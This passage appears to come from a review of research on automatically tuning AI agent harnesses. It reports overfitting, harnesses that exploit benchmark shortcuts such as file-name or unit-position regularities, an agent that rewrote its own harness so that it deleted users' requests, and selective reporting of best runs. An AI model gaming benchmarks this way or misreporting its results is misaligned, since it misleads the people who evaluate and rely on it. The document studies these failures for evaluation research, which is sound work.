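| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 53.0% |
| Average | 63.2% | 63.2% |

Each score averages two runs, so the changes for Opus and the mini model amount to about one success each in 68 attempts.

With 34 tasks, the result is much less precise than it looks. For a single model with a 63% pass rate, the standard error of the change is about 8 points, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between results before and after tuning. Averaging over three models and two runs reduces this error, but every run used the same 34 tasks. The experiment could easily have missed a true gain of 5 points.

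The paper concludes that the method is prone to "severe overfitting", which would mean large gains on the training tasks that disappeared on held-out tasks. But another of its experiments suggests that the method gained little on this benchmark, even on the tasks used for tuning. When the researchers tuned and scored on all 89 tasks, average pass@1 rose by only 2.1 points, from 67.6% to 69.7%. The search ran for only five rounds, compared with Meta-Harness's usual 20.

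The researchers offer two explanations: with just a command line, the models already solve most of the tasks they are capable of solving, and the remaining failures may come from the models rather than the harness.

### What the same budget buys without tuning

The experiment on all 89 tasks also compared tuning with simpler ways to use the same budget of five attempts per task. The methods had no access to the benchmark's tests in one condition, while in the other they received the pass or fail result of each attempt. The table gives averages over the three models.

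| Method | No test feedback, pass@1 | Test feedback, pass@1 | Test feedback, pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned harness, one attempt | 68.2% | 67.6% | – |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| One solution, revised repeatedly | 69.3% | 76.9% | 87.1% |
| One harness tuned across all tasks | 67.4% | 69.7% | 79.0% |
| A separate harness tuned for each task | 71.8% | 75.5% | 85.6% |

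With test feedback, five plain attempts beat the tuned harness by 12.3 points on pass@1. This comparison favors the plain attempts, because their pass@1 figure counts a task as solved if any of the five passed. On pass@5, which scores every method that way, the lead is 3 points, or fewer than three tasks. Differences of this size mean little here, because GPT-5.4 mini scored 59.4% in one set of runs and 56.9% in the other with the same untuned harness.

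The comparison still shows why budgets have to match. Tuning for five rounds gives the system five tries at every task. If a developer compares the result with a single untuned attempt, they will credit the harness with some of the gain that came from the extra tries.

Five plain attempts with test feedback are a useful baseline, but most users could not work this way because they have no hidden tests to pick out the successful attempt. The comparison also leaves out that a tuned harness can be reused on new tasks without another search, whereas the repeated attempts must be run again for each task. This advantage matters only if the improvement carries over to new tasks.

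### Gains on long games

The same researchers found large gains on long games. They chose games because agents still do badly at them, have to adapt to unfamiliar rules and get detailed feedback as they play. This time they began with well-engineered harnesses and tuned a separate one for each game. The comparison method kept the harness fixed and used the same budget to revise the agent's play.

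On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, the agent could rewrite its own memory, skills and tools during a run of 2,000 actions. The score measures how efficiently the agent completes levels compared with people. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3 with the fixed harness and 77.5 when it could change the harness, scoring higher on 19 games and lower on four. GPT-5.6 Terra rose from 21.1 to 38.2. The gains were much smaller when the agents could change only their memory, with Opus reaching 59.3 and Terra 25.9. The agents' self-written tools included one that compares successive frames of a game.

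On five games from another benchmark, EdgeBench, 12 hours of play produced smaller gains, from 48.3 to 54.7 for Opus and from 45.9 to 49.8 for GPT-5.4.

Unlike in the Terminal-Bench split, the agent rewrote its harness while playing the game that determined its score. The experiment therefore shows that agents can adapt to a task while working on it, but not whether a harness tuned on one game helps with another.

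### Weak and strong starting harnesses

Scale AI's *HarnessOpt-Bench* provides the clearest evidence that the starting harness matters. It asks a language model to improve a harness and uses three separate sets of tasks. The model sees full records on the development set but only an overall score on the validation set. It never sees the test set, which the server uses to evaluate the final harness after the model submits it.

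The main experiment used five models as tuners in 180 runs across four benchmarks. The Scale AI team repeated the experiment on two of the benchmarks with stronger and weaker starting harnesses. The paper reports gains as a share of the possible improvement, and the table converts them to scores. Each row is an average of 45 runs.

| Benchmark | Starting harness | Held-out score before | Average after tuning |
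|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (general questions) | Non-working stub | 0% | 31% |
| GAIA | OpenCode, an existing coding agent | 47.5% | 56% |
| GAIA | Working research agent | 59.6% | 60.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Non-working stub | 0% | 31% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Simple command loop | 24.1% | 34% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | OpenCode | 38.0% | 39% |

Tuning improved scores on unseen tasks, but the gains nearly disappeared when the starting harness was already good. When the starting harness is a stub that always fails, any working replacement counts as a large improvement. On Terminal-Bench, harnesses tuned from the simple command loop still scored lower on average than four of the five existing harnesses that the team ran unmodified. Much of the gain from a weak start may therefore come from rediscovering standard practice.

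The gains were also partly specific to one model. When the team ran the tuned harnesses with two other models, every harness kept only part of its gain on three of the four benchmarks. GAIA was the exception because its stub fails with any model.

The final test score was below the best validation score in 115 of 162 runs, and the Scale AI team could not tell whether selection or a mismatch between the validation and test tasks caused this. With neither effect, about 81 runs would be expected to score lower on the test. The extra 34 would be far too many to attribute to chance if the runs were independent, but all the runs on a benchmark shared the same validation and test tasks. Slightly harder test tasks on one or two of the four benchmarks could explain much of the excess.

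### Ten new tasks and a second round

In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, the company RELAI compared its own tuning method, RELAI-VCL, with GEPA and Meta-Harness. All three methods started from the same terminal agent, running GPT-5.5. In the first phase, each method had 200 attempts to tune the agent on 12 hard Terminal-Bench tasks. RELAI then added ten more hard tasks and scored the tuned agents on all 22 without further tuning. In the second phase, each method had another 200 attempts to tune its agent on all 22 tasks.

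Each agent attempted every task only twice, so the paper's percentages correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 24 or 44 attempts. Subtracting the first column below from the second gives the number of successes on the ten new tasks alone.

| Agent | 12 tuning tasks (of 24) | All 22 tasks (of 44) | Ten new tasks (of 20) | All 22 after second phase (of 44) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 15 | 25 | 10 | 25 |
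| GEPA | 17 | 24 | 7 | 32 |
| Meta-Harness | 16 | 30 | 14 | 26 |
| RELAI-VCL | 19 | 32 | 13 | 34 |

The paper gives 65.0% for RELAI-VCL on the new tasks, which is 13 of 20 and agrees with the subtraction.

GEPA reportedly scored 54.5%, below the untuned agent's 56.8%, but the difference is only one success in 44 attempts. On the new tasks alone, GEPA scored 35% and the untuned agent 50%, a difference of only three successes. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of that 15-point difference would also be about 15 points.

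The prompt GEPA produced is better evidence of overfitting. It grew from 5 lines to 103 in the first phase and 195 in the second, and the researchers found that the added text was lessons about particular tasks. Meta-Harness's change in the first phase was more general. It improved how the harness detects that a command has finished and how it handles malformed tool calls.

On the new tasks, Meta-Harness had 14 successes and RELAI-VCL had 13, although the researchers write in a summary that only RELAI-VCL showed positive transfer to unseen tasks. RELAI-VCL is distinctive in rejecting any change that breaks a task the agent could already solve, and the researchers suggest that this rule filters out narrow shortcuts. The idea is reasonable, but a difference of one success is too small to test it, and the researchers were evaluating their own company's method.

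The second-phase scores don't measure performance on new tasks, because by then every method had tuned on all 22. Meta-Harness's drop from 30 successes to 26 is less than one standard error.

### Where the gains come from

Two studies from October 2026 examined what tuned harnesses do differently. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, divided each gain on the tuning tasks into three parts by building two extra harnesses. One is the original harness with as much computation per task as the tuned harness uses, for example through repeated attempts and a majority vote. The other is the tuned harness with its shortcuts disabled. An AI agent looks for rules that exploit quirks of the benchmark, such as fixed answers or lookup tables, and a person checks the proposed changes. Then

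- overfitting = tuned score − tuned score with shortcuts disabled
- extra computation = original score with matched computation − original score
- remainder = tuned score with shortcuts disabled − original score with matched computation

The three parts add up to the whole gain. Because the audit can miss shortcuts, the overfitting figure is a lower limit, and the remainder is an upper limit on the improvement that might generalise.

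Ding and colleagues applied this to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and tuning method, including Meta-Harness. In the 21 with a statistically significant gain, on average, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%. Together they made up more than half of the gain in 14 of the 21.

The averages depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Thirteen of the 21 cases come from a set of multiple-choice maths questions and a simulated household, two benchmarks with easily exploited regularities. On a test of creative association, extra computation was the main factor, reproducing 5.1 of the 6.9 points gained with Claude Opus 4.8. On SWE-bench Verified, detected overfitting averaged only about 5% over five cases.

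Even there, a large remainder did not always mean that the harness had improved. In two of the five cases, the method detected no overfitting and no effect of extra computation, yet the tuned harness did worse than the original on held-out tasks. The remainder also includes any gains from fitting this sample of tasks in ways that a code audit would not reveal.

Outside the simulated household benchmark, the gain on held-out tasks was smaller than on the tuning tasks in 13 of 15 cases and less than half as large in eight. Four tuned harnesses did worse than the originals. The household benchmark differs because its shortcuts also work on held-out tasks, a problem discussed in the next section.

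Ding and colleagues also tested the usual safeguard of choosing the final harness by its score on a validation set. Across 16 cases with Meta-Harness, this raised the held-out score in ten and lowered it in six. The average improvement was about 8 points on both the household tasks and SWE-bench, and less than 1 point on the maths questions. In 14 of the 16 cases, the held-out gain was still smaller than the original gain on the tuning tasks.

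*Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether tuning a harness lets a model solve tasks it couldn't solve before or makes it more reliable on tasks it could already solve sometimes. The researchers tuned a harness with Meta-Harness, then ran the original and tuned versions 64 or 128 times on each task in a separate test set.

On LawBench, which involves predicting criminal charges, tuning the harness raised GPT-OSS-20B's pass@1 by 25 points over 100 test cases. This put it 16 points ahead of GPT-OSS-120B, a model about six times larger, running in the original harness. With 64 attempts per case, the tuned small model was only 3 points above its own baseline and 4 points behind the larger model. In the original harness, the small model had solved 53 cases at least once. In the tuned harness, it solved 49 of those and seven others, so most of the 25-point gain came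 from succeeding more often on the same cases.

That is still an improvement for a user who makes one attempt, and it held on unseen cases, but it is weaker evidence that the system can do anything new. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern on the hard questions in HotpotQA. Within 128 attempts, Qwen3-8B solved 71% of them in the original harness and 71% and 73% in two tuned harnesses, while the larger Qwen3-32B solved 78%. These percentages fit a set of 41 questions, so the highest and lowest scores differ by only three questions. On hard tasks in AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, tuning did increase the share the model could solve, from 83% to between 89% and 92%.

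Moving a harness to new datasets produced clearer failures. Kim and colleagues took the harness tuned on LawBench and two other classification datasets and ran it on three new ones, again with labelled examples. On the first attempt, it scored slightly higher than the original harness on two of them, but this advantage was gone by the second attempt. After 64 attempts, it scored 6 to 11 points lower on all three.

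The code explains part of this. The tuned harness chooses a prompt based on the number and average length of the labels. One prompt allows several labels per answer, which suits legal cases with several charges. The harness also chooses this prompt for Banking77, a set of bank customers' questions that each have only one correct label. The model then sometimes gave two labels, and the grader marked those answers wrong.

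### Harnesses that did carry over

Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, found gains on held-out tasks with a design that makes overfitting difficult. The starting harness was 49 lines of code. In each of five rounds, a model attempted 60 new tasks drawn equally from five benchmarks, read the records of its attempts and rewrote its own harness. Because the tasks changed each round, the search never scored two versions on the same sample. After early trials in which the harness accumulated rules that helped only with individual tasks, Xu also limited how many lines the model could add, from 500 in the first round down to 100 in the last.

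The table gives the average change on held-out tasks from all five benchmarks.

| Model | Change from starting harness | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | +5.3 points | 1.4 to 9.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +5.0 points | 1.5 to 8.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | +1.9 points | −2.0 to 6.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −9.2 points | −13.8 to −4.8 |

Three separate searches with GPT-5.6 Sol produced harnesses that scored within a point of one another. They were about as good as Codex, the harness OpenAI's engineers built for its models.

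Most of the improvement for GPT-5.6 Sol came from preventing breakdowns. The original 49 lines of code didn't limit how long a command could run or how much it could output, so one very long output could end the whole attempt. All four models added limits within two rounds. GPT-5.6 Luna also added code to delete old messages, and cut the remaining history from 480,000 characters to 48,000 over the next three rounds. On tasks that involved talking to a user, this deleted the user's requests. Xu's system accepted any version that ran, whatever its validation score, so it didn't stop Luna's decline.

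Xu also ran GPT-5.6 Sol's harness on five benchmarks that the search had not used. The average score rose by 12.5 points, but nearly all of that came from BrowseComp-Plus, which tests searching a large collection of documents. The score on that benchmark rose from 34% to 90%. The starting harness had crashed on 65 of its tasks because of overlong output, and the tuned one answered 57 of those 65 correctly. The average gain on the other four benchmarks was 1.6 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

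*MemoHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported a gain over a much stronger starting point. Its system stores lessons from past attempts and uses them to adjust the harness for each new task. With the model GPT-5.3-Codex, it scored 80.6% on held-out Terminal-Bench tasks, against 72.2% for Codex. But the held-out set had only 18 tasks, so the gain is about one and a half tasks. The standard error of the Codex score alone is nearly 11 points. The paper acknowledges that it gives no confidence intervals.

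They then tried the same harness with six other models, and all six improved, by about 10 points on average, so the gain probably doesn't depend on the behavior of one model. It could still reflect a lucky choice of tasks, because every model was tested on the same 18. On six other benchmarks, the harness tuned on Terminal-Bench raised three scores by 3 to 6 points and left the rest almost unchanged. The sizes of those three gains are consistent with samples of 33, 33 and 17 tasks, in which case each gain came from one additional solved task.

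### Why the results disagree

Five of these studies reported held-out scores on some version of Terminal-Bench. The last column of the table shows the approximate standard error of a single score, counting only the variation due to the choice of tasks.

| Study | Starting harness | Held-out tasks | Before | After | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* | Command line only | 34 | 63% | 63% | 8 points |
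| *HarnessOpt-Bench* | Simple command loop | 36 | 24% | 34% | 7 points |
| *HarnessOpt-Bench* | OpenCode | 36 | 38% | 39% | 8 points |
| *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* | Terminal agent | 10 | 50% | 35% to 70% | 11 to 16 points |
| Huang and colleagues | Codex | 18 | 72% | 81% | 11 points |
| Xu, GPT-5.6 Sol | 49 lines of code | 29 | 67% | 85% | 9 points |

How much tuning raises scores depends a good deal on the starting harness. *HarnessOpt-Bench* is the best evidence because it kept the tuners and the benchmark the same and changed only the starting harness. Xu's results also support this, since most of GPT-5.6 Sol's gain came from repairing crashes and timeouts that a mature harness would already prevent.

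How much tuning can help depends on how many failures the harness causes, which a low starting score alone does not show. One way to estimate this is to run the same model in a good existing harness. In Xu's study, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67% on Terminal-Bench with the 49-line harness and 78% with Codex, so a better harness could help. In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, a model scored 24% in the simple loop and 61% in the best existing harness. The Allen Institute team started with a similarly bare harness but believes that the remaining failures came mostly from its models, which would have left little for tuning to fix.

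Small samples could explain much of the remaining disagreement. Apart from Xu's 18-point difference and the gains from non-working stubs, few of the Terminal-Bench differences are clearly larger than chance. Suppose a harness truly raises a model's pass rate by 5 points from about 70%, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of results. For that gain to be twice its standard error, the experiment would need about 340 held-out tasks, nearly four times as many as Terminal-Bench has in total. Xu got closer to that precision by pooling held-out tasks from five benchmarks.

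## Experiments: shortcuts that held-out tasks do not reveal

Even several hundred held-out tasks would not expose every kind of benchmark hacking. A random split protects against fitting particular tasks, because a rule written for one training task does not help on the held-out tasks. But both sets come from the same benchmark, so they share its file layout, wording, answer format and tools. If a tuned harness exploits one of these conventions, it will do better on the held-out tasks too.

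If the file with the answer has the shortest name in its folder in seven out of eight tasks, a harness that opens the shortest-named file first will score higher on both the tuning tasks and the held-out tasks. The held-out score will then be a fair estimate of performance on more tasks built the same way, but not on folders that somebody else has named. A benchmark-wide shortcut is a regularity like this, which raises the score but isn't needed to solve the tasks. The shortcuts in the simulated household in Ding and colleagues' study were of this kind, so they kept working on held-out tasks.

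### Changing the presentation but not the tasks

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Genius*, looked for such shortcuts by changing how a benchmark presents its tasks while keeping every question and answer the same. A new presentation may make the tasks harder for any harness, so they compare the tuned harness with the one it started from:

- gain = tuned harness's score − starting harness's score
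- lost gain = gain on the original version − gain on the altered version

Suppose the starting harness scores 50% and the tuned one 60%. If both drop by 5 points on the altered version, the gain is still 10 points and the lost gain is zero. If they drop to 45% and 47%, the gain shrinks to 2 points and the lost gain is 8.

Their method, CHASE, sets two agents against each other.

1. The proposer edits the harness to raise its score on one set of tasks.
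2. The challenger reads records from a second set of tasks and suggests eight changes to the presentation that might erase the gain. It cannot edit the harness.
3. A program rejects invalid or repeated suggestions. CHASE tries two of the rest on the second set and picks the one that erases more of the gain.
4. CHASE measures the lost gain again on a third set, to avoid selection bias from picking the larger of two losses. If the loss is still large enough, the altered version goes into an archive.
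5. From then on, the proposer can keep a harness only if its lost gain is at most 5 points on every archived version. If no candidate qualifies, it returns to the starting harness.

After the last round, the final harness runs on a sealed set of tasks that neither agent has used.

The program in step 3 makes seven checks. The question and answer, the available information, the tools and resource limits, and the scoring must stay the same. The change must affect only the features that the challenger declared and follow the same rule for every question. It must also be repeatable and, where applicable, reversible.

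Zhu and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the gain that would remain if all the shortcuts disappeared. With 76 sealed tasks and two versions of the benchmark, the margin of error is at least 37 points at 97.5% confidence, so the bound is much less informative than the measured scores.

### Units in Treasury tables

One of their benchmarks, OfficeQA, has 246 questions about 697 US Treasury documents. Many answers depend on whether a table is in thousands or millions of dollars, and 58.1% of the questions mention such a scale. A table directly follows 95.2% of the unit statements in the documents. A harness could therefore learn to look just above a table for its unit, and this shortcut would also work on held-out questions.

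In the first round, the proposer added an instruction to keep track of units and loosened the search so that a document needed to match only one of the search terms. These changes added 8 successes in 98 runs on the tuning questions. The challenger's hypothesis was that the harness relied on the usual positions of units and notes, so it proposed collecting both above each table. On the altered version, the tuned harness had 5 fewer successes than the starting one. The lost gain on 24 new questions was 14 points, so CHASE archived the change.

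However, the code that made the change only put the text of each search result, in its original order, into a new field labeled "before". It didn't move any units or notes. When the researchers later moved the units and notes as well, the tuned harness's score changed by 0.00 points (95% confidence interval −3.9 to 3.7). The gain was evidently sensitive to the format of the search results, but the experiment doesn't support the idea that the harness relied on the position of units. Zhu and colleagues call that explanation a conjecture.

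The tuned harnesses also had only a small lead to lose on the 76 sealed questions. In 228 runs each on the original version, the starting harness succeeded 155 times, the CHASE harness 157, and a harness tuned with an existing method called HarnessEvolve 158. On the altered version, they succeeded 147, 155 and 153 times. Both tuned harnesses therefore led the starting harness by more on the altered version than on the original.

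### Ledgers with planted shortcuts

The strongest evidence comes from Syn-Ledger, a set of artificial arithmetic tasks that Zhu and colleagues built with known shortcuts. Each task has twelve documents, two of which contain the numbers needed for the answer. Five features can indicate which two: file name, folder depth, search rank, position of the records within the file, and file format. In the original version, seven eighths of the needed documents have the favorable value of each feature, such as a short name or a high search rank. In the neutral version, half of them do, the same share as among the other documents.

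The table gives results for 208 sealed tasks with three runs each, or 624 runs per score.

| Harness | Original version | Neutral version | Gain, original | Gain, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 81.89% (511 runs) | 15.22% (95 runs) | – | – |
| HarnessEvolve | 93.59% (584) | 18.27% (114) | 11.7 points | 3.0 points |
| Selected on the neutral version | 83.01% (518) | 32.69% (204) | 1.1 points | 17.5 points |
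| CHASE | 87.18% (544) | 38.30% (239) | 5.3 points | 23.1 points |

An ordinary held-out test would have favored HarnessEvolve, which lost about three quarters of its gain once the shortcuts were gone. CHASE led it by 20 points on the neutral version, with a 95% confidence interval from 14.7 to 25.5. Chance in the choice of tasks can't explain that difference, but the interval doesn't account for luck in the search, because the comparison uses one final harness per method. HarnessEvolve also made only three passes through its tuning tasks instead of the original 20.

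The starting harness dropped from 82% to 15% although nobody had tuned it. This may be partly because the neutral version is harder for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. An agent can open files only six times per task, and each opening shows half a document. In three quarters of the original tasks, both sets of needed records are in the first half of their documents. In the neutral version, one set is always in the second half, so the agent needs at least three openings instead of two. CHASE may have produced a harness that uses its limited openings well when evidence is hard to find, which is a useful skill but different from avoiding shortcuts.

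Extra difficulty does not easily explain why HarnessEvolve's gain shrank. Under the difficulty model used earlier for ImageNet, gains are measured on a scale where a uniformly harder test leaves them unchanged. On that scale, HarnessEvolve's gain fell from 0.61 to 0.12, while CHASE's rose from 0.22 to 0.73.

### Twenty-one programming tasks

Zhu and colleagues also tested coding agents, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, on hard tasks from a revised version of SWE-bench Pro. The altered version put tags around the description of each bug or feature and reversed the order of the fields in each tool's output, but kept all names and values the same. Each harness ran five times on each of 21 sealed tasks.

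| Harness | Successes, original (of 105) | Successes, altered (of 105) | Gain, original | Gain, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 59 | 60 | – | – |
| HarnessEvolve | 68 | 64 | 8.57 points | 3.81 points |
| CHASE | 71 | 71 | 11.43 points | 10.48 points |

HarnessEvolve's gain shrank by five runs because it had four fewer successes and the starting harness had one more. CHASE's gain shrank by one run, entirely because of the starting harness's extra success. Five runs of the same task are not independent, so the sample is closer to 21 observations than to 105. The confidence intervals for the differences between CHASE and HarnessEvolve include zero. The evidence that CHASE improved on the starting harness is stronger, since the interval for its 11.43-point gain is 1.9 to 22.9.

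Results from the search show how noisy the lost gain can be with so few tasks. This same change increased an earlier harness's gain by 16 points on the ten tasks in the challenger's set but reduced it by 16 points on the ten confirmation tasks. CHASE archived the change because of the second result. The search rounds also all used the same ten confirmation tasks, whereas each round on OfficeQA got new ones.

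A larger experiment could reduce this noise. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) rewrites parts of a codebase without changing what the code does, then compares agents on the original and rewritten versions. It tests eight combinations of model and harness 40 times on each of 54 tasks, for a total of 17,280 runs. Its confidence intervals account for variation between runs but not for the choice of tasks.

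### When is an adaptation a shortcut?

A large lost gain shows that a harness is sensitive to presentation. Whether that is a fault depends on where people will use the agent. Suppose an accounting firm keeps every client's final accounts in a folder called "signed". A new employee who learns to look there first is doing the job well, and tuning a harness to look there first is just as reasonable. The gain is real for this firm, but it would be misleading evidence about accounting work in general.

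Zhu and colleagues distinguish adaptation from shortcuts by whether the task requires the information being used. On a multiple-choice test, writing the answer in the format the grader expects is adaptation, while preferring option C because correct answers often appear there is a shortcut. For a coding agent, learning how a project runs its tests is adaptation, while reading later versions of the code that already contain the fix is a shortcut. They also allow a harness to rely on anything the deployment guarantees, such as the name of a field in a tool's output.

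Some improvements are clearly legitimate. Kim and colleagues describe a starting harness that repeated the user's question as its second search and, in 128 attempts, never reached the page that identified the producer of the film *Blow Out*. Writing a better second search would help with almost any collection of documents.

The Treasury tables are a harder case. All 697 documents, published between 1939 and 2025, contain tables with the units given before them, so an analyst who works with these documents would be right to learn the convention, and a harness built for them can reasonably use it too. But a company selling the harness for financial documents in general could not assume that other documents follow the same convention.

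The altered version can also lower scores for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. On FinanceBench, which asks about company filings, CHASE archived a change that added a field to every search result. The field gave an offset of minus ten lines, although the text hadn't moved. The change cut one tuned harness's gain by 9.8 points on 15 confirmation questions. An agent misled by such a field may be reading its input carefully rather than relying on a shortcut.

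The test is therefore most useful when the agent might meet the altered version in practice. For example, a software update could easily reverse the order of fields in a tool's output. If that change erases a harness's gain, the harness's users have a problem whether or not the original gain counts as a shortcut.

The same question arises when developers train a model on records of agents at work, because the model may learn the names of particular tools instead of what they do. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) tests for this by renaming the tools, first with synonyms and then with meaningless codes, and rejecting any command that uses an old name. The version with codes is a severe test, since even a capable person would work less well with tools called "z1" and "z2".

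### Model rankings under different harnesses

A harness can suit one model better than another, which makes it harder to tell which model is best. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, using 29,923 attempts from nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection of agent results. The data cover 13 harnesses and 54 models, counting each reasoning setting as a separate model.

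They split the variation in results into parts. Some comes from lasting differences between models (σ²_M), and some from how well particular models suit particular harnesses (σ²_MA). There are also differences in which tasks suit which models (σ²_IM), and a remainder that includes chance (σ²_e). For two harnesses running the same models on the same n tasks, the expected agreement between their rankings is

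(σ²_M + σ²_IM/n) / (σ²_M + σ²_IM/n + σ²_MA + σ²_e/n)

A value near 1 means the two harnesses rank the models in nearly the same order, while a value near 0 means the ranking under one harness barely helps predict the ranking under the other. The estimates ran from 0.151 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577) on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, to 0.852 (0.631 to 0.947) on CORE-Bench Hard. These intervals are wide, and each benchmark had only two or three harnesses, which is very few for estimating how much harnesses matter in general.

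### What more tasks can fix

Testing on more tasks reduces the luck in which tasks a benchmark happens to include. It doesn't remove an advantage that a model gets from its harness, because that advantage is present in every task. With unlimited tasks and h harnesses, the reliability of a model ranking can rise only as far as

σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MA/h)

If the two kinds of variation are equally large, the limit is 0.67 with two harnesses and 0.91 with ten. The table gives Hardy and colleagues' estimates for four benchmarks. The last column is for ranking complete agents, where the test should also measure any advantage from the harness.

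| Benchmark | Tasks | Harnesses | Model ranking now | Model ranking, unlimited tasks | Agent ranking now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 2 | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.974 |
| GAIA | 165 | 2 | 0.318 | 0.325 | 0.990 |
| τ-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | 3 | 0.572 | 0.669 | 0.944 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 3 | 0.841 | 0.892 | 0.972 |

Across all nine benchmarks, unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking by less than 0.1. A buyer choosing between finished agents can therefore trust these rankings much more than a researcher comparing the underlying models can. The researcher would benefit more from running each model in more harnesses. For claims about agent work in general, spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. But a reliable ranking can still be wrong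 about capability, for instance if every harness exploits the same shortcut.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports the more reassuring finding that changing the harness left the overall order of models broadly intact across eight benchmarks. One explanation it offers is that even a very good harness will rarely lift a weak model above a much stronger one. The two studies are compatible if models far apart in ability mostly keep their order while closely matched models change places. Hardy and colleagues note that reliability falls when the models on a leaderboard are close together.

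Leading models often have similar scores. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a SWE-bench Pro leaderboard where the top six scored within 4.9 points of one another in a standard harness. By comparison, *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found that a single model's SWE-bench scores typically varied by 15.6 points between harnesses. Repeat submissions with the same model and harness typically differed by 5.4 points, so chance and version changes account for only part of that range.

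The same paper reports that the sum of a model effect and a harness effect explains 98.9% of the variation in scores. This is weak evidence that harnesses shift all models equally, because the calculation fits 16 adjustable numbers to only 20 scores, so a close fit was almost guaranteed. If harnesses did shift all models equally, the choice of harness would not affect the models' ranking.

Direct comparisons are still small. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models in four harnesses on the same 15 customer-service tasks. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one harness and came last in another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led Claude Haiku 4.5 by one task in three of the harnesses and by three tasks in the fourth. With one attempt per task, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

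Some apparent harness effects come from faulty grading. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) examined τ-bench Airline, one of the nine benchmarks in Hardy and colleagues' study. The grader ran on 98% of attempts with one harness but 51% with another, whose attempts often ended without the signal that triggers grading. Grading the ungraded attempts closed the overall gap between the two harnesses and reversed 48 of the 351 pairwise orderings among 27 runs.

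## Surveys and leaderboard records: what developers report and leave out

### Publishing the best of many

A developer can make an agent appear to improve without changing it, by scoring it several times and publishing only the best result. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports ten runs of the model Qwen3-32B on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with the same harness and settings each time. The scores ranged from 21.4% to 26.4% and averaged 23.9%. Suppose a developer had reworded the prompt before each run, to no effect, and published only the 26.4%. Compared with a typical run of the original prompt, that would look like a gain of 2.5 points. Every published number would be true, but readers would need to know about the other nine runs to allow for the selection bias.

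The full experiment covered three models, two harnesses and two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. Across 60,000 attempts, the best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores varied at least as much at a temperature of zero, which should in theory make a model repeat itself exactly.

Changing the measure without saying so has a larger effect. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview scored 34.4% on pass@1 and 52.9% on pass@5, but it solved only 15.5% of the tasks in all five attempts.

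More runs reduce this noise, but small gains need many. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of δ at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

runs of each agent, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. If σ is 1.5 points, that means nine runs for a 2-point gain and 36 for a 1-point gain, the same figures that *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites from Bjarnason and colleagues' analysis. The formula leaves out the luck in which 500 tasks the benchmark contains.

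Some evidence suggests that published scores are higher than typical ones. For *AI Agents That Matter*, researchers at Princeton reran several published agents five times each. Many of the published scores were higher than the best of the five reruns, while some published baseline scores were lower than the worst. A single honestly reported run would beat all five reruns of the same agent by chance one time in six. Selective reporting could explain the pattern, but so could the bugs the researchers found in the agents' evaluation code.

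Ordinary significance tests do not solve the problem if each system has only one score. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2018 experiment by Reimers and Gurevych that compared single scores from two identical systems. Up to 26% of the comparisons showed a "significant" difference, instead of the expected 5%.

### Held-out sets in 33 agent benchmarks

A held-out set would catch much of this, if the benchmark had one. In a paper first released in 2024 and published in a journal in 2025, the Princeton researchers argue that the more general an agent is claimed to be, the more the held-out tasks should differ from those its developers can see. They sorted 33 agent benchmarks into four levels of generality and checked each for a suitable held-out set.

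| What the benchmark claims to measure | Example | What developers should not see | Benchmarks with a suitable held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of task under fixed conditions | School maths problems | Other tasks of the same kind | 1 of 2 |
| One kind of task under changing conditions | Booking a flight | Tasks under changed conditions, such as a redesigned website | 4 of 10 |
| Any task in one domain | Using the web | Other kinds of task | 3 of 18 |
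| Tasks in any domain | Using the web and controlling robots | Whole domains | 0 of 3 |

Only eight of the 33 passed. Seventeen had no held-out set and no stated plan to add one. The other eight had or planned a held-out set, but of a kind too close to the visible tasks.

The count was generous in one respect, because a benchmark passed if its developers had only stated an intention to create a suitable held-out set. Many benchmark papers also did not specify how general an agent the benchmark was meant to test, so the researchers inferred the level from how each paper presented its benchmark. A different reading could move benchmarks between rows, but it would not affect the 17 with nothing held out.

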